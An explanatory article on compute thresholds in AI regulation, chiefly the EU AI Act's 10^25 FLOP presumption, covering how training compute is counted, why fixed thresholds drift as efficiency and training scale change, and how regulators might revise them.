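# Fixed and Periodically Revised Compute and Capability Thresholds in AI Law

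## Compute and capability thresholds, and how a fixed number changes its effect

A compute threshold in AI law attaches duties to a model once its training computation passes a set amount. The best-known one is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can handle many different tasks) is among the most capable of its day if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Negotiators settled on the 10^25 figure in 2023. Since then developers have learned to reach the same ability with less computation, and their largest training runs have kept growing, so the unchanged figure no longer separates models as it did then. Legislatures can address this by letting someone revise the number, but whoever holds that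 power can loosen the law in steps that each look small.

### What the number counts

Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations over a model's whole training. People often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

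Training compute is calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates this for one Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week, it would execute about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, the chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Chips in real use fall short of their rated speed, so the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, adds a fourth factor:

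C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. That comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the 10^25 threshold. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would pass the threshold in a little over three weeks.

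A provider can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For many language models it is close to 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations to train. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that providers report both estimates, because a wide gap between them may reveal inaccurate reporting.

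Deciding what to count is harder than applying the formulas. The Act counts the computation used in all activities meant to raise a model's abilities before release. On the Commission's reading, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10 must count the work of producing all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation). The Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, within 30% of the true figure, so a provider could honestly report a run of 1.2 × 10^25 as 9.5 × 10^24.

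Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a very large dataset, because the later stages usually add about 1% and, in nearly every case they know of, no more than about 14%. That argument has weakened. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the reasoning model R1 on the later stages. This matters for drafting because changing the counting rules shifts the effective threshold just as changing the figure does, and far fewer people will notice.

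### Why operations stand in for ability

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but the case for counting operations instead rests on scaling laws, which are experimentally observed relationships between a model's training compute and its error. For a language model, this error, called "loss", reflects how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers increase compute together with data and parameters. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower loss.

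Ability at particular tasks tracks training compute less closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers hold that such jumps are a product of all-or-nothing scoring. The article responds that this scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't. On either view, compute gives drafters a fair idea of a model's general level but a poor idea of whether it has one specific dangerous skill. Erben and colleagues similarly report that compute weakly predicts average benchmark results over many tasks and does not reliably predict the result on any single task.

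Two further developments have weakened the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Newer models also use substantial compute while answering, for example by working through long chains of reasoning or trying a question many times. Training totals exclude this inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more inference compute. Neither the EU's threshold nor the American one imposes any duty based on inference compute.

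### Compute first, capability second

A capability threshold describes the worrying ability directly. For example, US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 describes a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This description is much more directly related to the harm than a count of operations is, but establishing whether a model fits it takes a finished or nearly finished model, good tests and agreement on what the tests show.

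Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute and capability thresholds in sequence. A compute threshold first identifies the models that deserve the regulator's attention and obliges their developers to study the risks. Evaluations against capability thresholds then determine which safeguards each model needs. Heim and Koessler accept that capability is the better guide to risk, but leave it out of the first stage because it is too hard to measure early.

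The strongest argument for using compute as that filter is that a provider can know a model will pass the threshold before its training ends. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out. A threshold of 10^25 also spares universities and small firms, since the same document puts the price of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Developers who use less compute to stay under the threshold also tend to produce a weaker model, which is what the regulator would want anyway.

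Regulators still depend on what providers tell them about compute use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. In principle, a cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

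### A presumption that the provider can rebut

Article 51 of the EU AI Act follows this two-stage logic. It places a model in the class "with systemic risk", which carries the heaviest duties, if the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article's second paragraph presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

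Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that the presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue in the same notification that its model does not belong in the class. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end; if it refuses, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model trained with far less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

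Whether a model is above or below the threshold therefore does not establish whether it is dangerous. The Act defines systemic risk in a separate article, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring a model to meet that definition as well as be highly capable. A very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards might then fall outside the systemic-risk class. The Commission's FAQ leaves some room for this, since it lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons".

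### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The United States set its threshold first. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected those models and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

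The EU took longer to set its threshold. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use, placing strict duties on software that screens job applicants but not on spam filters. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because one model can serve thousands of uses. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces how the member states and then the Parliament worked out separate rules for them. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had lobbied for such rules since 2021. The final negotiations ended in December 2023 with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk.

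Erben and colleagues can say only that the negotiators "likely" chose 10^25 to capture models that matched the most advanced of the time. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 postponed many other parts of the Act but left these dates unchanged (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

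Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace, the tenfold increase from the lower figure to the higher one would take about twenty months.

### Silent drift

Money limits in ordinary law are also subject to silent drift, a change in what a threshold catches although its number stays the same. Suppose a statute requires shops to report every cash payment above €10,000 because its drafters want the police to see unusually large sums. If prices double over twenty years and nobody amends the statute, the reports will include buyers of ordinary used cars, although parliament never decided to cover them.

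Inflation pushes a money limit one way. A compute threshold is under two pressures at once, and they pull against each other.

As developers buy more and faster chips, training runs grow and more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that nobody would still call leading. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Computation also gets cheaper, so the threshold gradually reaches smaller firms that the cost of training was supposed to keep below it.

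The other pressure is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. It improves with better data, model designs and training methods. Estimates of the yearly saving range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At the lowest estimate, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start needs about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A developer can then stay below the threshold and still produce an equally capable model, using a ninth of the compute that would trigger the duties.

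The leading developers mostly stay above the threshold. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to shrink budgets. Models that fall below the threshold are more likely to come from firms a step or two behind, which can now match the frontier ability of two years earlier at a fraction of the original cost. A fixed threshold can therefore become stricter and laxer in the same year, because it covers a growing number of large training runs while capable models from small runs fall below it.

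### Baseline creep

The obvious remedy is to let someone change the number, and Article 51 directs the Commission to amend its thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. In the shop example, suppose the minister may raise the reporting limit to keep pace with prices. Over some years prices rise by 30%. The minister raises the limit to €12,000, then €15,000, then €18,000, and each time describes the change as a modest step. A limit that had only kept pace with prices would be €13,000. Payments between €13,000 and €18,000, which the original law would have caught, now go unreported, although no single step was big enough to provoke opposition. This is baseline creep, a gradual loosening in which each change is compared with the previous position and never with the original level of protection.

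Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher European threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms. Relief for local companies is a poor basis for setting a safety threshold, but a higher number also has disinterested supporters. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would use up the regulator's limited testing capacity. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, and *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as in force in September, so the threshold's effect has drifted for several years while the number has stayed the same.

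Whether moving the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would count as creep depends on the law's original purpose. If the purpose was to catch every model at least as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP at the start, then after two years of change at the rates used above, the equivalent threshold would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^24, and 10^26 would be about ninety times too high. If the purpose was to catch the leading models of the day, the equivalent threshold would have risen sixteenfold over the same period to 1.6 × 10^26, and 10^26 would be slightly stricter than the original law.

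## Deciding what the threshold is meant to catch

A regulator cannot keep a threshold up to date without first knowing which models it is meant to catch. A compute threshold meant to catch models above a fixed level of ability falls over time, while one meant to catch only the leading models rises, so either lowering or raising the number could count as updating the law.

Suppose a law set its threshold two years ago at 10^25 FLOP, about the compute needed to train the best models at the time. A large laboratory now finishes training a model at the new frontier. An imitator matches the best model from the law's first year with a fraction of the compute that model took. A start-up renting now-cheap chips just passes 10^25 FLOP with a model that is average by the new standards but better than anything on sale when the law passed.

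A regulator with a fixed-capability target wants to cover every model above a set level of ability, whatever the year. This regulator lowers the threshold until it covers the imitator, so all three developers have duties. A regulator with a frontier target wants to cover the most advanced models of the day, and raises the threshold so that it covers only the large laboratory. Someone who mainly wants to limit the number or size of regulated firms also raises the threshold, but only until the start-up is no longer covered, and would do so even if the largest training runs had stopped growing.

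### Reasons to lower the number and reasons to raise it

According to Heim and Koessler, the main reason to lower a threshold is algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. But the same progress lets start-ups and university groups reach that level, so each time the threshold is lowered, it covers more developers with little money for compliance and gives the regulator more work. Efficiency is therefore also a reason to raise the threshold, a conflict Heim and Koessler call a "regulatory dilemma".

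Heim and Koessler add that efficiency sets only an upper limit on how quickly the threshold needs to fall, because the law is meant to prevent harm, and the harm a model is likely to do can change even if its capabilities don't. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend on the world as well as on the model. Defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do, for instance by finding the flaws in their own software first. Fewer people may be willing or able to misuse a model, and institutions may learn to cope with what it makes possible. If so, a threshold that tracks a constant level of risk could fall more slowly than efficiency improves, stay the same, or rise. Any of these trends could also go in the opposite direction, and Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold below the frontier might be justified if society fails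 to adapt.

Better knowledge is another reason to change a threshold. Regulators currently cover some models because they might be dangerous. Heim and Koessler expect such precautionary thresholds to rise as understanding improves. That holds only if test results are reassuring, since regulators could also learn that models below the threshold are more dangerous than anyone had assumed.

Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but it does not change what such a model can do. A regulator may raise the threshold to spare these developers from regulation, but Heim and Koessler point out that this means accepting a higher level of risk for society. Article 51 of the Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" as a ground for changing the threshold, which they suspect reflects a misunderstanding of this point. They also criticise the article for not listing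 better knowledge of which models are risky or changes in society's ability to cope as grounds.

Proposals to raise a threshold may argue that tests found the affected models harmless, or that the law covers too many firms. Evidence about the models can support or undermine the first argument, but the second can be true even if the models are as dangerous as ever. A drafter who raises the threshold to reduce the burden of regulation should record that reason, because otherwise the change will look like a technical correction.

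### Finding the top 10 to 20 models

The most detailed advice to the Commission favours a frontier target. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a level of ability over time. (Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the paper with Koessler, so the two are not independent.)

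One of their reasons is that nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency well at the largest scales, because the experiments would be prohibitively expensive and breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. A regulator who lowered the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability would be relying on an estimate that outsiders could not check.

Lowering the threshold would also bring in old models. A model trained years ago with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would become subject to the heaviest duties without having changed, unless the law exempted models by date of development. The workload is already hard to predict. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007.

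Erben and colleagues suggest that a threshold meant to catch frontier models should rise regularly, in line with the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. This advice assumes that training runs grow faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. If efficiency improved faster, smaller runs could produce models as capable as the leading ones, and the threshold might have to come down. Erben and colleagues call this the more pressing of two developments that could undermine their approach. The other is that developers might keep improving an old base model with post-training that uses little compute. They concede that the measurements are very uncertain, and the assumption looks fragile, since it holds only near the bottom of the range of efficiency estimates given earlier.

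They would use other rules to cover models that match an earlier frontier with less compute, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

A list of 10 to 20 models doesn't quite target the frontier, however. If thirty models are about equally capable at the top, a limit of twenty exempts ten of them, and if two laboratories pull far ahead, the list fills up with models well behind theirs. Erben and colleagues would set the exact number based on the market and the regulator's capacity, so their recommendation combines a frontier target with a limit on workload.

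They also leave policymakers to decide whether the main goal is to learn "what is coming down the pipeline" or to capture every model at a particular level of ability. An official who cites the study in support of 10^26 still has to justify that goal separately.

### Whether the EU AI Act has already chosen

Under the wording of the Act, the threshold appears to be meant for models at the frontier. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what has been recorded in "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Neither provision mentions an absolute level of ability.

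Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to a set of models that changes over time. They argue that if the legislators had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, such as the day the Act entered into force, they would have named the date for legal certainty. The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) likewise treats "the most advanced models" as a deliberately broad standard that the legislators expected to evolve.

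The European Commission also leans toward defining the class of models with systemic risk by comparison with other models. Article 3 of the EU AI Act describes systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", but in its guidelines the Commission calls it specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and on its website it describes the class as "the most advanced or most impactful" models. On this reading, a model can leave the class without changing if enough others overtake it.

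The phrase "state of the art" gives one argument against this reading. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, says that, according to "the state of the art at the time of entry into force", compute was one relevant approximation of a model's abilities. There the phrase refers to scientific knowledge about how to measure ability, not to which models are leading. If it means the same in Article 51(3), the Commission's task is to keep the measuring method current, and the article doesn't specify whether the target moves. But the recital also helps Heim and Koessler, since the drafters attached a date to the phrase there and not in Article 51(3).

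The examples in Article 51(3) don't fit a pure frontier target very well either. The first, algorithmic improvements, is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep ability constant. The second, better hardware, doesn't change the ability of a model trained with a given amount of compute. The main reason to raise a frontier threshold would be growth in the largest training runs, which the list omits, although "such as" leaves room for it.

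Recital 111 also requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of capabilities "and associated systemic risk". A threshold raised only because the leading models had improved would predict a model's rank, but might predict its risk poorly. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission uses when it designates a model itself, contains at least one fixed test that doesn't depend on how good other models are. A model with 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market. However, Article 51 ties designation to capabilities or impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, which brings back the comparison with the most advanced models.

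The Act's general purpose does little to settle what the threshold should catch. Its aims in Article 1 include "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, which would be hard to reconcile with freeing a dangerous model from obligations because a more dangerous one had appeared. But the same sentence lists support for innovation.

On balance, the definition in Article 3 seems to move with the frontier, and the counterarguments are too indirect to overturn that reading. They do weaken the claim that the compute threshold must therefore rise. The provider of an overtaken model can try to rebut the presumption, although the legislators expected such attempts to succeed only "exceptionally" (Article 52(2)). The Commission could also leave the threshold unchanged on the ground that older models above it are still likely to pose systemic risk. Only the Court of Justice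 can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its FAQ, but the Commission will enforce its own reading until the Court rules otherwise.

### Whether last year's frontier is still dangerous

The argument for a fixed-capability target is that a dangerous model stays dangerous when better ones appear. If a 2024 model could guide an amateur through the hard steps of making a poison, an equally able 2026 model can do the same. The danger may even have grown since then. The first such model probably belonged to one of a few companies with security staff and a reputation to lose, but two years of efficiency gains put that capability within reach of developers with far smaller budgets.

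Supporters of a frontier target reply that defences improve too. Erben and colleagues note that a once risky model may stop being risky because other AI models help defend against it, or because society has become more resilient. This is plausible for hacking, because companies can fix the flaws a new model finds in widely used software, leaving less for an equally able model to exploit a year later. It is much less plausible for poisons, because the human body can't be patched the way software can. Supporters would need separate evidence for each hazard, and a single compute threshold cannot rise for hacking while staying the same for poisons.

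Separate thresholds for separate fields would help in principle. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such thresholds make sense. Researchers have published little on whether scaling laws hold in biology. Specialised biological tools also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers.

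A regulator's limited staff is a good reason to choose carefully which models to examine first, and a weaker reason to raise the threshold and shorten the list. An office that can examine 20 models thoroughly gains little from a list of 500, but in the EU most of the duties fall on the provider. When a higher threshold drops a model from the list, all of these duties end, including the ones that require almost no work from the regulator.

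A threshold aimed at the frontier is good for early warning. The largest new models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, and testing them shows regulators what cheaper models will be able to do a few years later. On its own, though, a threshold that rises with the frontier can miss those cheaper models. If testers find a dangerous skill in a leading model in 2026, a cheap model with the same skill could fall below the raised threshold in 2028.

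A drafter can cover that gap with a second instrument, using compute to identify new models and a description of the dangerous skill to identify later copies. The EU's closest equivalent is designation, which the Commission can start on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Designation works only if someone notices the model, so raising the threshold is easier to defend once the Commission has shown that it looks for capable models below it and designates them.

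### Compute as a poor stand-in for risk

Some critics think compute tracks danger too loosely to serve any of these aims, so choosing between them is a distraction. Sara Hooker made this argument in a 2024 essay, when she headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents it to policymakers. The critics dispute both the link between compute and ability and the link between ability and risk.

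Cohere lists small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. Better data, later fine-tuning and new designs explain much of the difference. However, the small model in each of these pairs came out after the large one, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and release date. The comparison also uses parameter counts rather than training compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use a lot of compute.

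The examples are therefore good evidence of silent drift, which is a bigger problem for a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability than for one meant to catch frontier models. The first needs a new estimate of the right number every time methods improve, while the second needs compute only to distinguish the leading models from others of the same period.

Cohere argues that compute is a poor measure of risk. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when a refrigerator and a dangling live wire can draw the same power. A model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital notes, and a small model trained on toxic data can do harm at any level of compute. Heim and Koessler agree with much of this, but they answer that Hooker misjudges the function of the threshold, which is only the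 first filter in their two-stage scheme. Rules on copyright, privacy and particular uses should apply regardless of compute, as they largely do in the EU. Cohere accepts that compute thresholds have some merit and asks for other measures alongside them.

The remaining disagreement is about how much should depend on the number. The objection to relying on it applies more strongly to the EU's threshold than to the American one, because developers who cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold must also reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler suggest that the EU's codes of practice adjust these safeguards to the results of testing.

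The critics' alternatives rely on measurements that come too late. Cohere proposes covering the models that score in the upper percentiles of regularly updated tests, which would target the frontier by ability. But test results are not available in time for a first filter, and a developer could deliberately make a model score badly. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, prefer the number of users, which reflects how many people are exposed and is harder to manipulate. (Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, lists Amazon and Microsoft among the members that supported or contributed to the project.) User numbers are also unknown before release, and they would miss a model that helps a few people make weapons.

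Meyers and colleagues are more persuasive about the models that a compute threshold misses. A small model distilled from a larger one may inherit its risks. The Commission's guidelines treat the small model as part of the original if the same provider made both, but not if another company did the distilling. A model distilled by another company could therefore fall below the 10^25 threshold while keeping much of the larger model's ability. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such models would also catch many harmless ones of the same size, so a regulator who wants to find the risky ones would have to test the models themselves.

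## Measuring how far a fixed threshold has drifted

Once a regulator has chosen a target, it can calculate what the threshold would have to be today to keep meeting it. The calculation uses the original threshold, its age in years, and the yearly growth rates of training efficiency and scale.

Call the original threshold T0 and the number of years t. Suppose developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same ability, while the largest training runs grow s times bigger each year. Then:

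fixed-capability threshold = T0 / g^t

frontier threshold = T0 × s^t

The frontier figure is (g × s)^t times the fixed-capability figure, so the two move further apart every year.

The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, so t is 3 in December 2026. To still cover every model as capable as those it covered in 2023, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 by then if efficiency improves threefold a year, or to 4.6 × 10^22 if it improves sixfold. To still cover only the leading models, it would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^27 if the largest runs grow fivefold a year. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of 3,375 if g is 3, and 27,000 if g is 6.

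The result also depends on the starting date, so a proposal that gives a drift figure without one can't be checked. Counting from August 2025, when the duties began to apply, gives a fixed-capability threshold of 2.3 × 10^24 for December 2026 at the threefold rate, about six times the figure above. December 2023 is the better start because the negotiators were considering the models of that time.

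### Falling below the line for general-purpose models

The European Commission ordinarily treats a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models with systemic risk are a subset of general-purpose models. If the systemic-risk threshold were 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the sixfold result, the law would presume exceptional abilities in models that the Commission does not normally regard as general-purpose. The fixed-capability threshold fell below 10^23 FLOP in mid-2026 at the sixfold rate, and will do so in early 2028 at the threefold rate.

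The 10^23 FLOP criterion is a rough estimate. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, it corresponds to the compute typically needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The eight reference models that the Commission's experts examined took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, a tenth of the final figure, according to Orrick. The European Commission also allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model below 10^23 counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

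In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models already above 10^23, with another 126 that might be. Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to around 10^23 would put hundreds of models under the heaviest duties.

The formula for estimating compute from a model's design implies that 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 7.7 trillion tokens. If the sixfold rate holds, somebody should be able to produce a model of that size that matches the best models of 2023. A regulator could ask to see one before acting on the arithmetic.

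### How fast efficiency improves

Everything in the fixed-capability calculation hangs on g, and researchers disagree about it by more than a factor of ten.

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* compiles results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each model predicted the next fragment in standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law in which the same data and parameters count for more each year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so eight months gives 2.8 and the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3. The study covers only pre-training, leaving out later fine-tuning and anything that makes a finished model more useful.

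Predicting text is some way from the abilities a legislator worries about, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

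C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the ability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the factor is about 6.

Estimating k is difficult because it requires groups of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The researchers had only three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Two groups gave yearly savings of fourfold and fivefold, while the third, Llama 3.1, gave twentyfold, which the researchers could not explain. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods at each date rather than the most capable models.

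*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The slope gives the yearly reduction in compute needed. Across levels, the median yearly reduction for 2023 to 2025 was sixteenfold, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement was about sixtyfold. The author expects a reduction of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

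These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The text-prediction study measures the average reduction in pre-training compute over a decade. The benchmark study estimates how much less compute the leading developers need, and it excludes distilled models. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how little compute anyone needs to reach a level others have already reached, including all training after pre-training. Catching up should be easier, since the imitator knows the goal is attainable and can often learn from a stronger model's output.

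Catch-up is the relevant measure for a law that targets a fixed capability, but MIRI's figure has several weaknesses. Trend lines through a handful of record-setting models are very noisy, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions cases in which this method produced a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may also have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, which would raise their scores more than their real ability. Finally, MIRI takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, which infers some of them from benchmark scores when a developer discloses nothing, so the comparison of compute with ability is partly circular in those cases.

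There may also be no single g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes small-scale experiments with older and newer training methods. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the tested improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, and the savings grew with the size of the run. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, on which today's language models are built. Most of the rest came from better balancing of model size against training data.

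Both changes were complete before the EU chose its number, so any later savings must come mainly from something else, and Epoch AI suspects better data. If savings depend on scale, a rate measured on the small models of the 2010s is weak evidence about runs of 10^25 FLOP, and a rate measured on the newest and largest runs may exceed the saving available at the fixed level of ability that a 2023 law was written to cover. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the paper's yearly rate of 2.23 at 10^23 FLOP comes from extrapolating the curves by five orders of magnitude.

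Epoch AI reviewed the estimates, and its best guess is tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch researcher Anson Ho, lead author of both the text-prediction study and the benchmark study, calls the evidence shoddy. He says one of his papers may have overstated the rate considerably because it assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment.

Because the calculation raises g to the third power, a modest disagreement about the yearly rate becomes an enormous one about the threshold:

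| Source of the rate | What it measures | Yearly factor g | 10^25 becomes, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8–5.3) | 4.4 × 10^23 (6.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, benchmark scores | 6 (1–50) | 4.6 × 10^22 (8 × 10^19 to 10^25) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10 (2–50) | 10^22 (8 × 10^19 to 1.25 × 10^24) |
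| MIRI | Expected catch-up | 20 (2–200) | 1.25 × 10^21 (1.25 × 10^18 to 1.25 × 10^24) |

The lowest numbers in the table are not credible. A single Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs 1.25 × 10^18 operations in a little over an hour, and nobody will train the equal of a leading 2023 model in that time. Even MIRI's sixtyfold rate, kept up for three years, would cut the training time to under two days on one chip. Rates like these may hold for a year or two of rapid catching up at particular levels, but they can't be compounded from 10^25 downwards.

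The evidence that the fixed-capability threshold has fallen is stronger than the evidence of how far. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the threshold would now be eight times lower than the number in the Act. The Act's 10^25 would still be right only at the very bottom of the benchmark study's range, where efficiency did not improve at all. An official who needs one figure can defend something between 10^23 and 10^24 as cautious, but not as precise.

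### How fast the largest runs grow

The other rate, s, seems much better known. Published estimates of yearly growth in training compute range from fourfold to fivefold, which puts the frontier threshold for December 2026 between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27. The ends of that range differ by a factor of about two, compared with many thousands for efficiency.

The result still needs checking against actual training runs. Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and its newest entries date from mid-2025. The largest is xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. No model on the list would reach a threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

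Growth since mid-2025 may have closed that gap, but in December 2023 the threshold was only a fifth of the largest training run, that of Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep that proportion, a threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 needs a largest run of about 6 × 10^27, nearly 14 times Grok-3. A fifth of Grok-3 is 9 × 10^25. On this basis, the often-proposed figure of 10^26 was about right for a frontier target in mid-2025, and a regulator would need evidence of much larger runs before raising the threshold to 10^27.

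The most capable models are also no longer necessarily those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, its leading model of August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend.

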